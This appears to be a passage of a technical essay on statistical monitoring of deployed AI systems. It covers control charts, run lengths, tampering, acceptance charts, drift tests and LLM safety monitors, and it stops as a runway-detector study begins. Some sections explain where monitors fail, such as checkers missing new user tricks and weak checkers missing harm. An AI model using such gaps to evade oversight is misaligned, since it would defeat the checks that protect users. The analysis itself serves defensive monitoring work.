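Engineers compare alarm rules by their average run length, which is the average number of samples taken until an alarm. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, an appendix to an online textbook on control charts, gives one formula for a process that has not changed and another for one that has. Without a change, the average run length is 1/α, where α is the chance that a sample falls outside the limits. For three-sigma limits, α is 0.0027, which gives an average run length of about 370. After a change, it is 1/(1 − β), where β is the chance that a sample fails to reveal the change. Ideally the first number would be infinite and the second would be one, but widening the limits raises both.

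The distribution of violation counts is slightly skewed, so the exact figure for the audit is one false alarm every 280 weeks on average, or about every five years. There is a 10% chance of a false alarm within the first 30 weeks. An operator that charts fifty behaviours this way should expect a false alarm every five or six weeks.

Run length is measured in samples, so 370 weekly samples span seven years but 370 hourly samples span 15 days. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that most researchers assume an average run length of 200 or 370, but they want users to choose one by weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of missed alarms. In one study they cite, on dengue-carrying mosquitoes, the target was ten years between false alarms, which meant a run length of 10 for yearly data and 120 for monthly data.

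### The safety limit as the only alarm

Suppose the safety limit is 1.0%, and the operator investigates only when the auditors find more than 100 violations in a week. An update then doubles the true rate to 0.80%. The weekly count now averages 80, with a standard deviation of 8.9. A control chart that signals at 59 or more would have a 99% chance of signalling in the first week. A count above 100 occurs in only 1.3% of weeks, so the operator would take an average of 78 weeks to start investigating.

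| True rate | Mean wait, control chart | Mean wait, alarm above 1.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40% (no change) | 280 weeks | Effectively never |
| 0.50% | 9 weeks | Effectively never |
| 0.60% | 2 weeks | Effectively never |
| 0.80% | 1 week | 78 weeks |
| 1.00% | 1 week | 2 weeks |

A rate of 0.80% is acceptable by the operator's own standard, which is a good reason not to withdraw the assistant. The doubling is still worth reporting because it adds 20,000 serious violations a week, or about 1.5 million over the mean wait. The cause would have been easy to find in the first week, when only one update was new. The assistant has also lost most of its margin, since a rise of 25% would now take the rate to the limit, compared with 150% when it was 0.40%.

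Lowering the alarm to 0.59% while still calling it the safety limit would give an earlier warning. But staff would soon learn that crossing it is usually harmless, and might not take a crossing seriously when it is harmful.

### The baseline as the safety limit

Now suppose the safety limit is 0.10% and the rate stays at 0.40%, but the operator acts only when the control chart signals. The chart gives a false alarm about every five years, and in the meantime the assistant produces 15,000 more violations a week than the limit allows. For a stable process with an unacceptable average, NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control* recommends experiments or other improvement work.

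The breach would have been visible in the audit data at once. An assistant with a true violation rate of 0.10% would produce 22 or more violations in fewer than one week in 1,000. Even 22, the lowest weekly count that the control chart accepts as routine, is therefore strong evidence that the assistant is over its safety limit.

Because a week at 0.10% counts as unusual, repairing the assistant would set off the alarm, and a rule that automatically reverses any update followed by an alarm would undo the repair. Using a baseline as a standard also sets a looser limit for worse systems. An assistant that averages 0.10% has an upper control limit of 0.19%, while one that averages 0.80% has a limit of 1.07%. A week at 0.9% would therefore set off the alarm for the first assistant but not the second, although users of both would face the same risk.

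Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, looked for lasting differences of this kind among Dutch intensive care units. Each year a national registry compares each unit's deaths with the number expected given how ill its patients were. A unit counts as in control if the ratio stays within limits that allow for chance. The data covered 88 units and 759,498 admissions from 2013 to 2023. Even among results inside the narrowest limits, units differed by more than chance could explain. For two similar patients at two randomly chosen units, the odds of dying were typically 13% higher at one than at the other. Some units had high ratios year after year and still counted as in control. Termorshuizen and colleagues warn that a high ratio does not necessarily mean poor care. Their limits also compare hospitals with one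 another, whereas the audit compares an assistant with its own past.

### A baseline that follows recent data

Some operators may prefer to compare each week with the average of the previous twenty, so that the baseline stays up to date. If the violation rate grows by 1% a week, from 0.40% to 0.404% and so on, it reaches about 1.0% after 92 weeks, because 1.01⁹² is about 2.5.

Once this growth has lasted twenty weeks, each new week's rate is about 11% above the average of the previous twenty. That gap is 0.7 standard errors at first and 1.0 when the rate reaches 1.0%, but an alarm requires three. Sampling variation will still push the count over the limit about twice in the 92 weeks. The count is nearly always back inside the limits the week after an alarm, so anyone who investigates will look for a cause specific to the week of the alarm and find none.

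If the original limits stay in place, there is about a 90% chance of an alarm in the first 30 weeks, before the rate reaches 0.55%. By week 40, more than half of all weeks trigger one. The moving baseline loses this warning because each slightly worse week is included in the standard for the next, much as NASA came to accept recurring damage to its space shuttles.

A baseline can need updating because equipment wears out, users change and products get redesigned. Citing work on control charts for multi-agent systems, Xie also notes that a fixed baseline may not suit agents that learn or drift. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend a maintenance phase that includes updating the baseline of a stable process. They are more wary of "self-starting" charts, which update after every sample that does not trigger an alarm, because these rely on assumptions that may be impossible to verify. Someone also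 has to decide which changes to correct and which to build into the new baseline.

Comparing old baselines with new ones makes slow growth easy to see. In this example, the first twenty weeks average 0.44% and the same weeks a year later average 0.75%. Each average covers 200,000 conversations, so the difference is about twelve standard errors. An operator can therefore update its baseline safely if it makes each update an explicit decision, keeps the earlier baselines for comparison and leaves the safety limit unchanged.

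### Very large samples

If a judge model grades a million conversations a week instead of 10,000, the standard error falls to 0.0063 percentage points and the control limits tighten to 0.38% and 0.42%. A rise from 0.40% to 0.42% will then trigger an alarm about half the time, although few operators would want to investigate it.

If the underlying rate also varies between weeks by the 0.05 percentage points assumed earlier, about 71% of weeks will fall outside the limits even when nothing unusual is happening, giving an average run length of 1.4 weeks. Statisticians call this overdispersion, meaning more variation than the formula for a proportion predicts. Mohammed, Panesar and colleagues warn in *Statistical process control charts for attribute data involving very large sample sizes* (2013) that it can lead health workers to take the wrong action, because routine variation looks like a series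 of special causes.

A table in *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, a chapter of the same online textbook, covers twenty weeks at English emergency departments, with 266,000 to 296,000 attendances in each. On average, 4.7% of patients waited more than four hours. The usual formula puts the control limits at about 4.6% and 4.8%. Because 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside those limits, the chart can't help anyone decide which weeks to investigate.

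David Laney, a statistician, proposed widening the limits to match the variation between weeks. The method has three steps:

1. Express each week's distance from the average in standard errors.
2. Find the average absolute difference between one week's figure and the next, and divide it by 1.128, the ratio of that average to the standard deviation in stable, normally distributed data.
3. Multiply the distance from the centre line to each limit by the result.

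If sampling error is the only source of variation, the multiplier is close to 1 and the limits hardly change. For the emergency departments the multiplier is 10.6, which moves the limits to about 3.4% and 6.0%, and all twenty weeks fall inside them.

Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026), in *The I′-chart*, describe a related chart that also works for averages. It estimates variation from successive differences and widens the limits in weeks with less data. For proportions, its limits match Laney's. In one example, the average blood-sugar reading at a Danish children's diabetes clinic appeared to jump in April 2020, when the clinic saw far fewer patients because of the first lockdown. Once the limits allowed for the smaller number of patients, the jump was within ordinary variation. Anhøj and colleagues caution that charts of this type are relatively insensitive to small or gradual changes.

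Wider limits can also hide lasting problems. In the Dutch data, 98 of the 877 yearly results had deaths above the 95% limits, when chance alone should produce about 22. After the registry widened its limits to 99.8% and added an allowance for overdispersion, only four results were above them. Termorshuizen and colleagues report that the typical difference in odds between units classed as in control rose from 13% to about 20%. An allowance for overdispersion treats all the extra variation as routine, including any part that comes from units with a real problem.

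The other remedy is for the operator to state the smallest change worth investigating. If it decides to ignore rises of less than 0.10 percentage points, an alarm should go off only when the audit gives good evidence that the rate is above 0.50%. Allowing three standard errors, the alarm would go off at a measured rate of 0.71% with 10,000 conversations and 0.52% with a million. A larger sample then makes it easier to detect rises above 0.10 points without causing more alarms for smaller ones. Zwetsloot and colleagues trace the idea of widening limits for highly capable processes to the 1950s, and complain that virtually all research on monitoring still assumes that every change, however small, should be found as quickly as possible. The 0.50% threshold is a judgement about what deserves an investigation, so it does not replace a safety limit of 1.0%.

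### Treating every bad output as a special cause

If the auditors find 40 violations in an ordinary week, tracing each one and adjusting the assistant to prevent it would be what Deming called tampering. He demonstrated the problem with a funnel experiment, which he credited to the statistician Lloyd Nelson. Georgantzas and Orsini describe it in *Tampering Dynamics*. Someone drops a marble through a funnel aimed at a target on a sheet of paper, marks where it comes to rest, and repeats. The marble lands in a slightly different place each time. One rule is to leave the funnel alone. Another is to correct for every miss, so that if the marble stops two centimetres to the right of the target, the funnel is moved two centimetres to the left from its last position.

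Correcting in this way doubles the variance. If positions are measured from the target, and successive drops have random errors *e₁*, *e₂* and so on, each with variance σ², then the first drop lands at *e₁* and the funnel moves to −*e₁*. The second lands at *e₂* − *e₁*, so the funnel moves from −*e₁* to −*e₂*. Every later drop lands at its own error minus the previous one. The two errors are independent, so their variances sum to 2σ². Pyzdek notes in *Tampering effects and diagnosis* that the results remain stable under this rule, so people may never notice the extra variance.

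The same thing happens in the audit if the operator can change the violation rate predictably, for example with a filter threshold, and does so each week to cancel the latest departure from 0.40%. Most of that departure is sampling error, so the operator is moving a true rate that had been constant. The spread of the weekly figures rises from 0.063 to 0.089 percentage points. If the figures are normally distributed, false alarms against the original limits would come every 30 weeks instead of every 370. The average stays at 0.40%, so the adjustments prevent no harm.

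Deming described two worse rules. The first places the funnel as far from the target as the last marble landed, but on the opposite side, and the marble swings from side to side ever more widely. The second places the funnel directly over the last resting point, so the marble wanders off, and after *k* drops the variance is *k*σ². Georgantzas and Orsini compare this second rule to redrawing a building's plans from the previous set each time, so that small mistakes accumulate. An operator would risk the same thing by calibrating each new judge model on the previous one's verdicts.

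Shraim (2018), in *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, tried something similar with a toy catapult in a university course. Three student volunteers first fired it without adjusting it, and the control limits were 11.1 inches apart. When they were told to hit a target at 80 inches and allowed to adjust the catapult, the average moved slightly closer to the target, from 82.1 to 78.9 inches, but the limits widened to 28.1 inches. They then made simple improvements, such as holding the catapult steady and releasing it the same way each time, and the limits narrowed to 8.9 inches. One team did all three stages in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the final improvement, but it can't explain why the spread grew in the second stage.

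The funnel result depends on the centre of the process staying fixed. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that this is rarely true in industries that run continuously, such as chemical production, where active control has worked very well for decades. If a process drifts, one miss helps to predict the next, so correcting for it can reduce the variation. An assistant that depends on changing documents and users may drift too, and if it does, leaving its settings alone is not necessarily the best policy.

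Patching a prompt resembles moving the funnel when the patch shifts general behaviour in response to a few random failures. Typically, a team would tell the assistant to be more cautious about medicine after one bad answer, then relax the instruction after users complain about refusals. The analogy fails when a patch permanently removes an identifiable weakness. Engineers can read a failed conversation to look for the cause, whereas they could not work out why a marble missed from its position alone. If 12 of the 40 weekly violations use the same trick, blocking it lowers the count to 28.

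How much patching achieves also depends on how many different weaknesses there are. Suppose every patch works perfectly and has no side effects. If the 40 weekly violations come from a pool of 400 equally common weaknesses, fixing every one the auditors find would bring the weekly count down to 10 in about 14 weeks. If the pool contains 40,000, a year of the same work would lower the count only from 40 to 38. The operator can get an idea of which case applies by combining several months of violations and sorting them by cause. If most causes appear only once, the operator needs to change the model or its training.

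### A reference period that already contains the fault

Suppose a filter has been misconfigured since launch, doubling the violation rate. The operator records an average of 0.80% over the first twenty weeks and calculates control limits of 0.53% and 1.07%. No week falls outside these limits, because the fault was present throughout. If the safety limit is 0.50%, the violation rate looks stable but unacceptably high, which normally calls for a redesign. Yet repairing the filter would bring the rate to 0.40%, within the safety limit.

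A fault present for only part of the period is easier to find. If the rate was 0.40% in fifteen weeks and 1.20% in five, the average is 0.60% and the usual formula gives limits of 0.37% and 0.83%. The five bad weeks are well above the upper limit, so the operator can investigate them and recompute the limits without them, as with Shewhart's Type A pieces. Zwetsloot and colleagues caution against discarding points that have no known cause, because removing valid data biases the baseline.

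Laney's wider limits can undo this protection. If the five bad weeks come together at the end, there is only one large jump between successive weeks, and the upper limit is about 0.92%, still well below 1.20%. If they are scattered among the good weeks, there are ten large jumps, the upper limit rises to about 1.8%, and the fault falls within the "routine" variation. An operator using this method should first look for an explanation of the variation, for instance by checking whether the bad weeks share a server or software version.

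No calculation on the reference data alone will reveal a fault that was present the whole time the data were collected. The operator needs something outside the data to compare them with, such as a safety limit, a similar product or a test of the filter on conversations with known answers.

### A single severe answer

The main objection to relying on control charts is that some events require action whatever the chart shows. Suppose one conversation in a million contains working instructions for a nerve agent, and five people a week receive them. The audit will include such a conversation in only about 1% of weeks, and when it does, the audit's count might rise from 40 to 41, a sixth of a standard error. Charting these answers separately would not solve the problem, even if the operator could find every one. The upper control limit for an average of five a week is 11.7, so a week with eleven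 such answers would count as routine.

This objection is correct and supports a separate limit on each output. Such a limit uses no baseline or average, so the operator can respond to a single prohibited answer without first deciding whether the assistant has changed.

An emergency change after a nerve-agent answer may be justified, even though the Deming Institute lists adjusting a process when a result is outside its requirements as an example of tampering. In the funnel experiment, a miss to the left is as bad as a miss to the right, but here giving a nerve-agent answer is much worse than refusing a harmless question. A hastily built filter might refuse thousands of harmless chemistry questions and still be worth having until engineers can build a better one. The control chart remains useful for the longer-term decision. If nerve-agent answers keep appearing at a steady five a week, the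 assistant's ordinary operation is producing them, and dealing with each one as it arrives will not bring the assistant within a limit of zero.

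## Tests that alarm only when a change matters

If an assistant breaks the rules in 0.40% of conversations and the safety limit is 1.0%, its rate can rise somewhat without exceeding the limit. Its operator may want an alarm that ignores small rises but goes off before the rate is clearly over the limit. In a 1957 article in *Industrial Quality Control*, Richard Freund described a chart that does this for factories. Machine-learning researchers have developed similar tests since 2021.

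### Acceptance control charts

Freund's acceptance control chart plots sample averages, like an ordinary control chart, but engineers calculate its alarm line from the specification limit. ISO's *Control charts* (2020), the current international standard for the method, gives the example of a die that stamps out machine parts. The die wears at a rate that depends on the hardness of each batch of metal, so the average size of the parts keeps shifting. An ordinary chart would signal repeatedly, each time for a real cause that nobody can economically remove, but the engineer only needs to know when the die needs repair.

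Let USL be the upper specification limit, σ the standard deviation of single items and n the number of items in a sample. The engineer first chooses a tolerable share of defective items and finds the process mean that would produce it. If the items are normally distributed, this "acceptable process level" lies k₁ standard deviations below the limit, where k₁ depends on the chosen share. Sample averages vary around the process mean with a standard error of σ/√n, so a process running exactly at the acceptable level will often produce averages above it. To avoid rejecting such a process, the engineer adds k₂ standard errors:

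alarm line = USL − k₁σ + k₂σ/√n

In *Building an Acceptance Chart*, Holmes and Mergen use specification limits of 40 and 60, a standard deviation of 1 and samples of nine. They set both k₁ and k₂ to 2. The acceptable level is then 58, where about 2.5% of items exceed 60. The standard error is a third, so the upper alarm line is at 58.67. The same steps from the lower limit give 41.33. If the process normally averages 50, an ordinary control chart would have limits of 49 and 51. A shift to 55 would put practically every sample mean outside those limits, but it would not set off the acceptance chart. At that level, only about three items in ten million would exceed 60.

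This line protects the producer better than the customer. A process with a mean of 59 has 16% of its items over the limit, yet each sample still has a 16% chance of averaging less than 58.67 and passing. ISO therefore also defines a "rejectable process level", at which the engineer wants to reject the process almost every time. To guard against passing such a process, the engineer subtracts the allowance for sampling error from that level instead of adding it. If 58 is the rejectable level, the line falls from 58.67 to 57.33. A safety limit needs the lower line, because passing a process that breaches the limit is the more serious mistake.

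An engineer who fixes both levels also fixes the sample size. The formula in ISO's *Acceptance control charts* (1993), an earlier version of the standard, is

n = ((z_α + z_β)σ / (RPL − APL))²

where APL and RPL are the acceptable and rejectable levels, and z_α and z_β are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to the two tolerated risks of error. With levels of 57 and 58 and a 5% risk of each error, the engineer needs samples of 11 and draws the line at 57.5. ISO calls the range between the two levels the indifference zone. Adjusting a process in that zone would not be a waste of time, but its output is still usable.

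An ordinary control chart does not specify the risk of missing a bad process. Major (2015) therefore argues in *Acceptance Control Charts* that a point inside the limits doesn't justify accepting the process, because it means only that there are no grounds for saying the process has changed. Holmes and Mergen would go further and drop the word "control" from the name of Freund's chart, since acceptance and control are independent questions.

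ISO still requires engineers to check stability, using a separate chart of the spread within samples. Suppose the mean is 55 and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 3. Nearly every sample will still average less than 58.67, but about 5% of items will now exceed 60. ISO also restricts the method to processes with a high capability index.

For rates, the 1993 standard sets the acceptable and rejectable levels as proportions. In the weekly audit of 10,000 conversations, the operator could make the safety limit of 1.0% the rejectable level and accept a 5% chance of missing a breach in any one week. The standard error at 1.0% is 0.10 percentage points, so the alarm line is 0.84%, or 84 violations. The acceptable level, at which about 5% of weeks would give an alarm, is about 0.7%.

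If the true rate rises to 0.80%, this alarm goes off after about three weeks on average, compared with 78 weeks for an alarm set at the safety limit. It would usually take about ten years to detect a rise to 0.60%, which the ordinary control chart would signal in two weeks. An operator that wants to find the causes of smaller rises therefore has to keep the ordinary chart as well.

William Woodall and Frederick Faltin extended the idea of an indifference zone to control charts in general in *Rethinking control chart design and evaluation* (2019). They divide the possible values of the monitored quantity into in-control, indifference and out-of-control regions, and want charts to quickly detect only changes of practical importance. Their main concern is false alarms, which multiply as companies monitor more variables more often. ISO describes the opposite view, that engineers should minimise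 every deviation from the target, as one extreme. It warns that pressure to tighten an already capable process could encourage tampering.

### Pre-control

Pre-control uses only the specification limits, not an estimate of the process's spread. Consultants at Rath & Strong, including the statistician Frank Satterthwaite, developed it in the 1950s, according to the quality-management website iSixSigma. The middle half of the permitted range is the green zone, the rest of the range is yellow, and everything outside it is red. With limits of 40 and 60, the green zone runs from 45 to 55.

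Production begins once five parts in a row are green. The operator then checks two parts at a time, and stops to adjust the machine if both are yellow or either is red.

These rules can stop a good process. With Holmes and Mergen's standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 57, both parts are yellow in about 95% of checks, although only about one part in 740 exceeds the limit. The rules also prompt pointless adjustments to a process that varies too much. If the mean is exactly on the target of 50 and the standard deviation is 5, about 4.6% of parts are defective and one check in six still calls for an adjustment. Ledolter and Swersey conclude in *An Evaluation of Pre-Control* (1997) that the method is not an adequate substitute for control charts and is likely to cause tampering when capability is poor.

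They also doubt that the start-up test can identify poor processes. With a standard deviation of 5, the first five parts have a 15% chance of all being green. If the operator starts counting again after each failure, the process will pass after 18 parts on average.

The textbook *Statistical Methods for Quality Improvement* names Bhote and Shainin among those who consider pre-control superior to control charts, and cites evidence that Motorola used it extensively. Pre-control was originally meant to help machine operators decide whether they had set up a machine correctly. This use is the strongest case for it, because a newly adjusted machine has no history from which to calculate control limits, and the operator needs only the drawing of the part. *Pre-Control and Some Simple Alternatives* (Steiner, 1997) proposed modifications, including a green zone of adjustable width. Other versions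 bring back an estimate of the spread.

An operator launching a new assistant also has no baseline, but five good results are much weaker evidence about rare violations than about the diameter of a shaft. Five conversations without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 45%.

### Testing for harmful shifts

In machine learning, a model's risk is its average loss on some chosen measure, such as the share of answers it gets wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test whether this risk has risen by more than a tolerance ε. (They first posted the paper in 2021.) If R_S is the original risk and R_T the risk in deployment, the two hypotheses are

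H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε

H₁: R_T > R_S + ε

Under H₀, the inputs may have changed a great deal, but the model's performance is no more than ε worse. Nobody knows either risk exactly, so the test uses a confidence bound for each:

1. Before deployment, the team runs the model on a sample of cases with known answers and calculates an upper bound U on the original risk. The probability that U is too low is at most δ_S.
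2. After each new labelled case or batch, the team calculates a lower bound L on the average risk since deployment. The probability that L is ever too high, however many times the team recalculates it, is at most δ_T.
3. The alarm goes off when L > U + ε.

A false alarm can happen only if U is too low or L is too high at some point, so the chance of ever having one is at most δ_S + δ_T. The method requires a bounded loss but assumes nothing else about the shape of the data's distribution. One version allows conditions to keep changing throughout deployment.

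An ordinary confidence bound is valid for only one check, at a sample size chosen in advance, so it is not enough for the second step. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated 1,000 sequences of up to 1,000 outcomes in which nothing changed, and recalculated an ordinary bound with a 10% error rate as the data came in. Before long, the bound had been wrong at least once in more than 10% of the sequences. Dividing the 10% among all the checks keeps the overall error rate to at most 10%, but makes the bounds much wider.

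Suppose a model got 12% of 10,000 test cases wrong and the tolerance is two percentage points. An upper bound on the model's test error rate, with a 2.5% chance of being too low, is about 12.6%, so the alarm goes off when the lower bound on its error rate in deployment passes 14.6%. If the deployment error rate is 16%, an ordinary lower bound would typically pass that line after about 2,800 labelled cases. A bound that stays valid under constant checking would need roughly 13,000. The second figure uses a formula for normally distributed data from Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*.

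Uncertainty in the first step makes the alarm more lenient. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, with 1,000 original cases, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the measured risk, which raised the effective tolerance from five points to about 7.5. A team that tests its model on fewer cases before launch will therefore get later alarms.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried the method on images. They trained a small neural network on clean handwritten digits and then gave it altered ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of ten points. Over 50 runs for each alteration, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like a milder change than blurring the digit or drawing a zigzag across it. In a second experiment, a network gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the test checked how often the set included the right one.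 With a tolerance of five points, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently set off the alarm.

Because the test uses the average risk since deployment, a long good record can hide a recent decline. After a year at a 12% error rate, a jump to 20% would have to last four months before the average since launch reached 14%. To fix this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every point in time and responding to the first alarm. The chance of ever having a false alarm is then no longer limited to δ, but the run length, which is the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, is at least 1/δ. Shekhar and Ramdas, who propose another method with a guarantee on run length, say that detecting real changes quickly requires tolerating an occasional false alarm.

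### Monitoring with few true labels or none

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test requires the correct answer for every case it uses, and these answers often have to come from human experts. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number needed by having a second model label many more cases. They use the cases with known correct answers to correct the second model's bias. Suppose the second model marks 10% of 1,500 answers as wrong. On another 100 answers, it marks 11 as wrong and human experts mark 14. It undercounts the errors by three percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 13%. The false-alarm guarantee holds however poor the second model is, because the correction removes its bias on average. A more accurate second model makes the estimate less variable, so alarms come sooner.

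In their experiments, each time step supplied one case with a true label and 15 without, and the permitted chance of a false alarm was 25%. They first monitored an image classifier as Gaussian noise in the photographs gradually increased. The true risk crossed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which used only the true labels, did so at about step 800. An earlier method that used no true labels raised no alarm in the period studied.

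In the language-model case, Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from 2024, as it answered questions from established benchmarks in medicine, common sense and other subjects. From step 200 they introduced harder questions, which a larger model had failed. The risk crossed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method using true labels alone raised one at about step 530.

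The improvement is modest, and the combined method still took about 220 steps to detect the problem, during which the model answered some 3,500 questions. The choice of labeller made a larger difference. In a comparison of five labellers, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. In a separate run without a harmful shift, false alarms stayed below the target rate.

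Without true labels, any guarantee has to rest on an assumption about how the model fails. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict which cases the first will get badly wrong, and then track the share of cases it flags. Their false-alarm guarantee requires that wrongly flagged cases become no more common in deployment than they were in the original data, which an operator can't check without labels.

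*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) measures disagreement instead. Its method, D3M, gives a classifier a final layer that can produce many slightly different sets of predictions for the same inputs. D3M compares each set with the model's average prediction and records the highest rate of disagreement. It repeats this on many samples of reference data to establish how much disagreement is routine. In deployment, it raises an alarm when disagreement reaches the top 10% of the reference values.

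They compared D3M with seven other methods on three datasets where the model's performance was known to have deteriorated. The table gives the share of deteriorations each method detected from 50 unlabelled inputs. Detectron is an earlier method that also uses disagreement.

| Data | D3M | Detectron | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 69% | 82% | 98% |
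| A newer set of everyday photographs | 74% | 83% | 68% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 99% | 96% | 89% |

D3M's main advantage over Detectron is that it doesn't need to keep the original training data or retrain models during monitoring, which may be impossible with private medical records. But D3M's results varied widely between runs. For heart disease, its detection rate with 20 inputs averaged only 25% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

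Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 performed about as well in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included more and more patients of other ages, its performance clearly fell and D3M detected the change.

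D3M's alarm threshold is a control limit, because it is based on the routine level of disagreement between predictions. Crossing it indicates harm only if disagreement rises when the model makes more mistakes. Disagreement may not rise if the correct answer changes while the inputs stay the same. For example, after a regulator withdraws a drug, a model may keep recommending it as consistently as before, and the error will not be visible in either the questions or the level of disagreement.

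### An absolute limit

All these tests for harmful shifts compare the deployed model with its own past performance, so they share the weakness of a control chart used as a safety limit. If the original error rate was 12% and the tolerance is two points, an error rate of 13% satisfies H₀ and should not set off an alarm, even if the highest acceptable rate is 5%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas note that replacing the relative threshold with a fixed one is easy. If c is the highest acceptable risk, the hypotheses become

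H₀: R_T ≤ c

H₁: R_T > c

and the alarm goes off when L > c. The original risk, its upper bound and the tolerance all drop out. With c at 5% and a true error rate of 13%, roughly 300 labelled cases would typically be enough for an alarm. An operator can run both tests on the same labels, using the relative one to detect deterioration and the absolute one to detect a breach of the safety limit.

Even with an absolute limit, the absence of an alarm does not show that the model is safe. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and early in deployment there may be too few labels to detect even a serious breach. Major objected to accepting a process based on an ordinary control chart for the same reason. To show that the risk is acceptable, the operator has to reverse the test and assume that the risk is above c until an upper bound on it falls below c.

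### Thresholds on a checking model's score

Tests of average risk come too late to stop a particular harmful answer. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues study a monitor that works while the model is still writing its answer, in the July 2026 workshop paper *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. A checking model repeatedly estimates the probability that the output is safe, and the alarm goes off the first time this estimate falls below a threshold.

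The operator chooses a target, such as flagging no more than 5% of safe outputs, and one of two procedures then uses labelled examples to set the threshold. With 999 safe examples, the simpler procedure picks the highest threshold that flags at most 49 of them. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% on average over possible sets of examples. The stricter procedure keeps the rate below the target with high probability for the particular set used. The operator can instead set a target for missed detections, and the procedure then picks the lowest threshold that meets it, regardless of how many false alarms result.

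Schirmer and colleagues compared their monitor, a simple threshold, with two versions of e-valuator, a more complicated method that learns how scores change during an output. On mathematical problems, they monitored solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and Mistral-7B, which got 26%. Their monitor was competitive with e-valuator at detecting wrong solutions and typically flagged them earlier, about halfway through.

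The quality of the checking model mattered more. On FineHarm, a collection of harmful and harmless exchanges, the monitor used a checker trained for that task and caught nearly all harmful outputs. On conversations in which people had deliberately attacked a model, it used a general-purpose checker called Llama Guard and always caught fewer than 80%. Results were worse still when the monitor relied on Mistral's own confidence in its words, which requires no separate checker. When allowed to flag about 30% of correct mathematical solutions, the monitor caught roughly half of the wrong ones this way, compared with more than 90% using a dedicated checker. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that a monitor is only as good as its signal. Calibration can keep a weak checker's false alarms within a target, but the monitor will still miss harm that the checker's scores don't reflect.

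The guarantees also require the labelled examples to resemble deployment traffic. If users find a new trick that the checker scores as safe, the rate of missed detections can rise even if the threshold stays the same.

A monitor can meet its target while the assistant exceeds its safety limit. Suppose an assistant has five million conversations a week, and 0.40% of them contain violations. A monitor that catches 80% of violations and flags 5% of safe conversations will stop 16,000 violations a week and interrupt about 249,000 harmless conversations. The violations it misses amount to 0.08% of all conversations, which is within a safety limit of 0.10%. If the assistant's violation rate doubles, the monitor can still catch 80% of violations, but the ones it misses will amount to 0.16% of all conversations, which is over the limit.

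## Experiments on whether unusual behaviour is unacceptable behaviour

Many monitoring tools measure how far an input, an answer or a day's traffic departs from a reference set, without checking whether the AI system's answers are right or harmful. Their users assume that the unusual cases are also the bad ones. Researchers who know the correct answers can test that assumption by counting how many errors a tool catches and how many good answers it rejects.

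### Unusual images and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, test the assumption with image classifiers. They distinguish inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data from inputs that the model classifies correctly. Machine-learning researchers call inputs outside the first set "out of distribution". The first set depends only on the data, while the second depends on the particular model and changes when the model is retrained.

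Unusual behaviour and unacceptable behaviour overlap only partly. A model may classify a strange picture correctly and an ordinary one incorrectly, so a monitor that rejects only strange pictures will discard some correct answers and let some errors through.

To measure the mismatch, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three collections of small images with nine sets of unusual ones. Three of the nine sets showed classes of object that the model had never learned, three contained ordinary test images that the researchers had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained images altered by attacks designed to cause errors. Using two network designs with the resulting 27 datasets gave 54 cases.

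The researchers knew which images were unusual, so they could simulate a detector that identifies unusual images perfectly and measure how well it caught the model's errors. Recall is the share of errors that the detector rejects, and precision is the share of its rejections that are errors. Precision was 1 for unfamiliar classes, because a model can't correctly name a class it wasn't trained on. But the median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these cases the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was worse for the altered and attacked images, and precision was also considerably lower.

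In an example from Guérin and colleagues, a classifier classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, but only 80.4% after the researchers doubled the brightness. With 1,000 images of each kind, it would make 63 errors on the originals and 196 on the bright ones. A perfect detector of bright images would catch 196 of the 259 errors, or 76%, but would also reject 804 correct answers. It is also unclear how bright an image must be to count as unusual. Guérin and colleagues regard any such boundary as subjective, whereas anyone with the right label can tell whether the classifier made an error.

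In a comparison of six real monitors, the ranking by skill at finding unusual images differed from the ranking by skill at finding errors. An operator who picks a monitor using a benchmark of unusual inputs may therefore pick one that is worse at finding errors.

A monitor that treats all of a classifier's training data as normal also learns the classifier's mistakes as normal. One classifier got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. In a smaller experiment, Guérin and colleagues left misclassified images out of the reference data for one monitor, and its mean recall rose from 0.75 to 0.77 while its precision stayed at about 0.68. This small gain supports quality engineers' habit of removing known faults before they compute control limits.

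### A runway detector with three monitors

In April 2026, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, extended this work to aircraft landing. They trained a small neural network to find the runway in images taken during an approach. By their strict criterion for locating it, the network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. They gave it three monitors:

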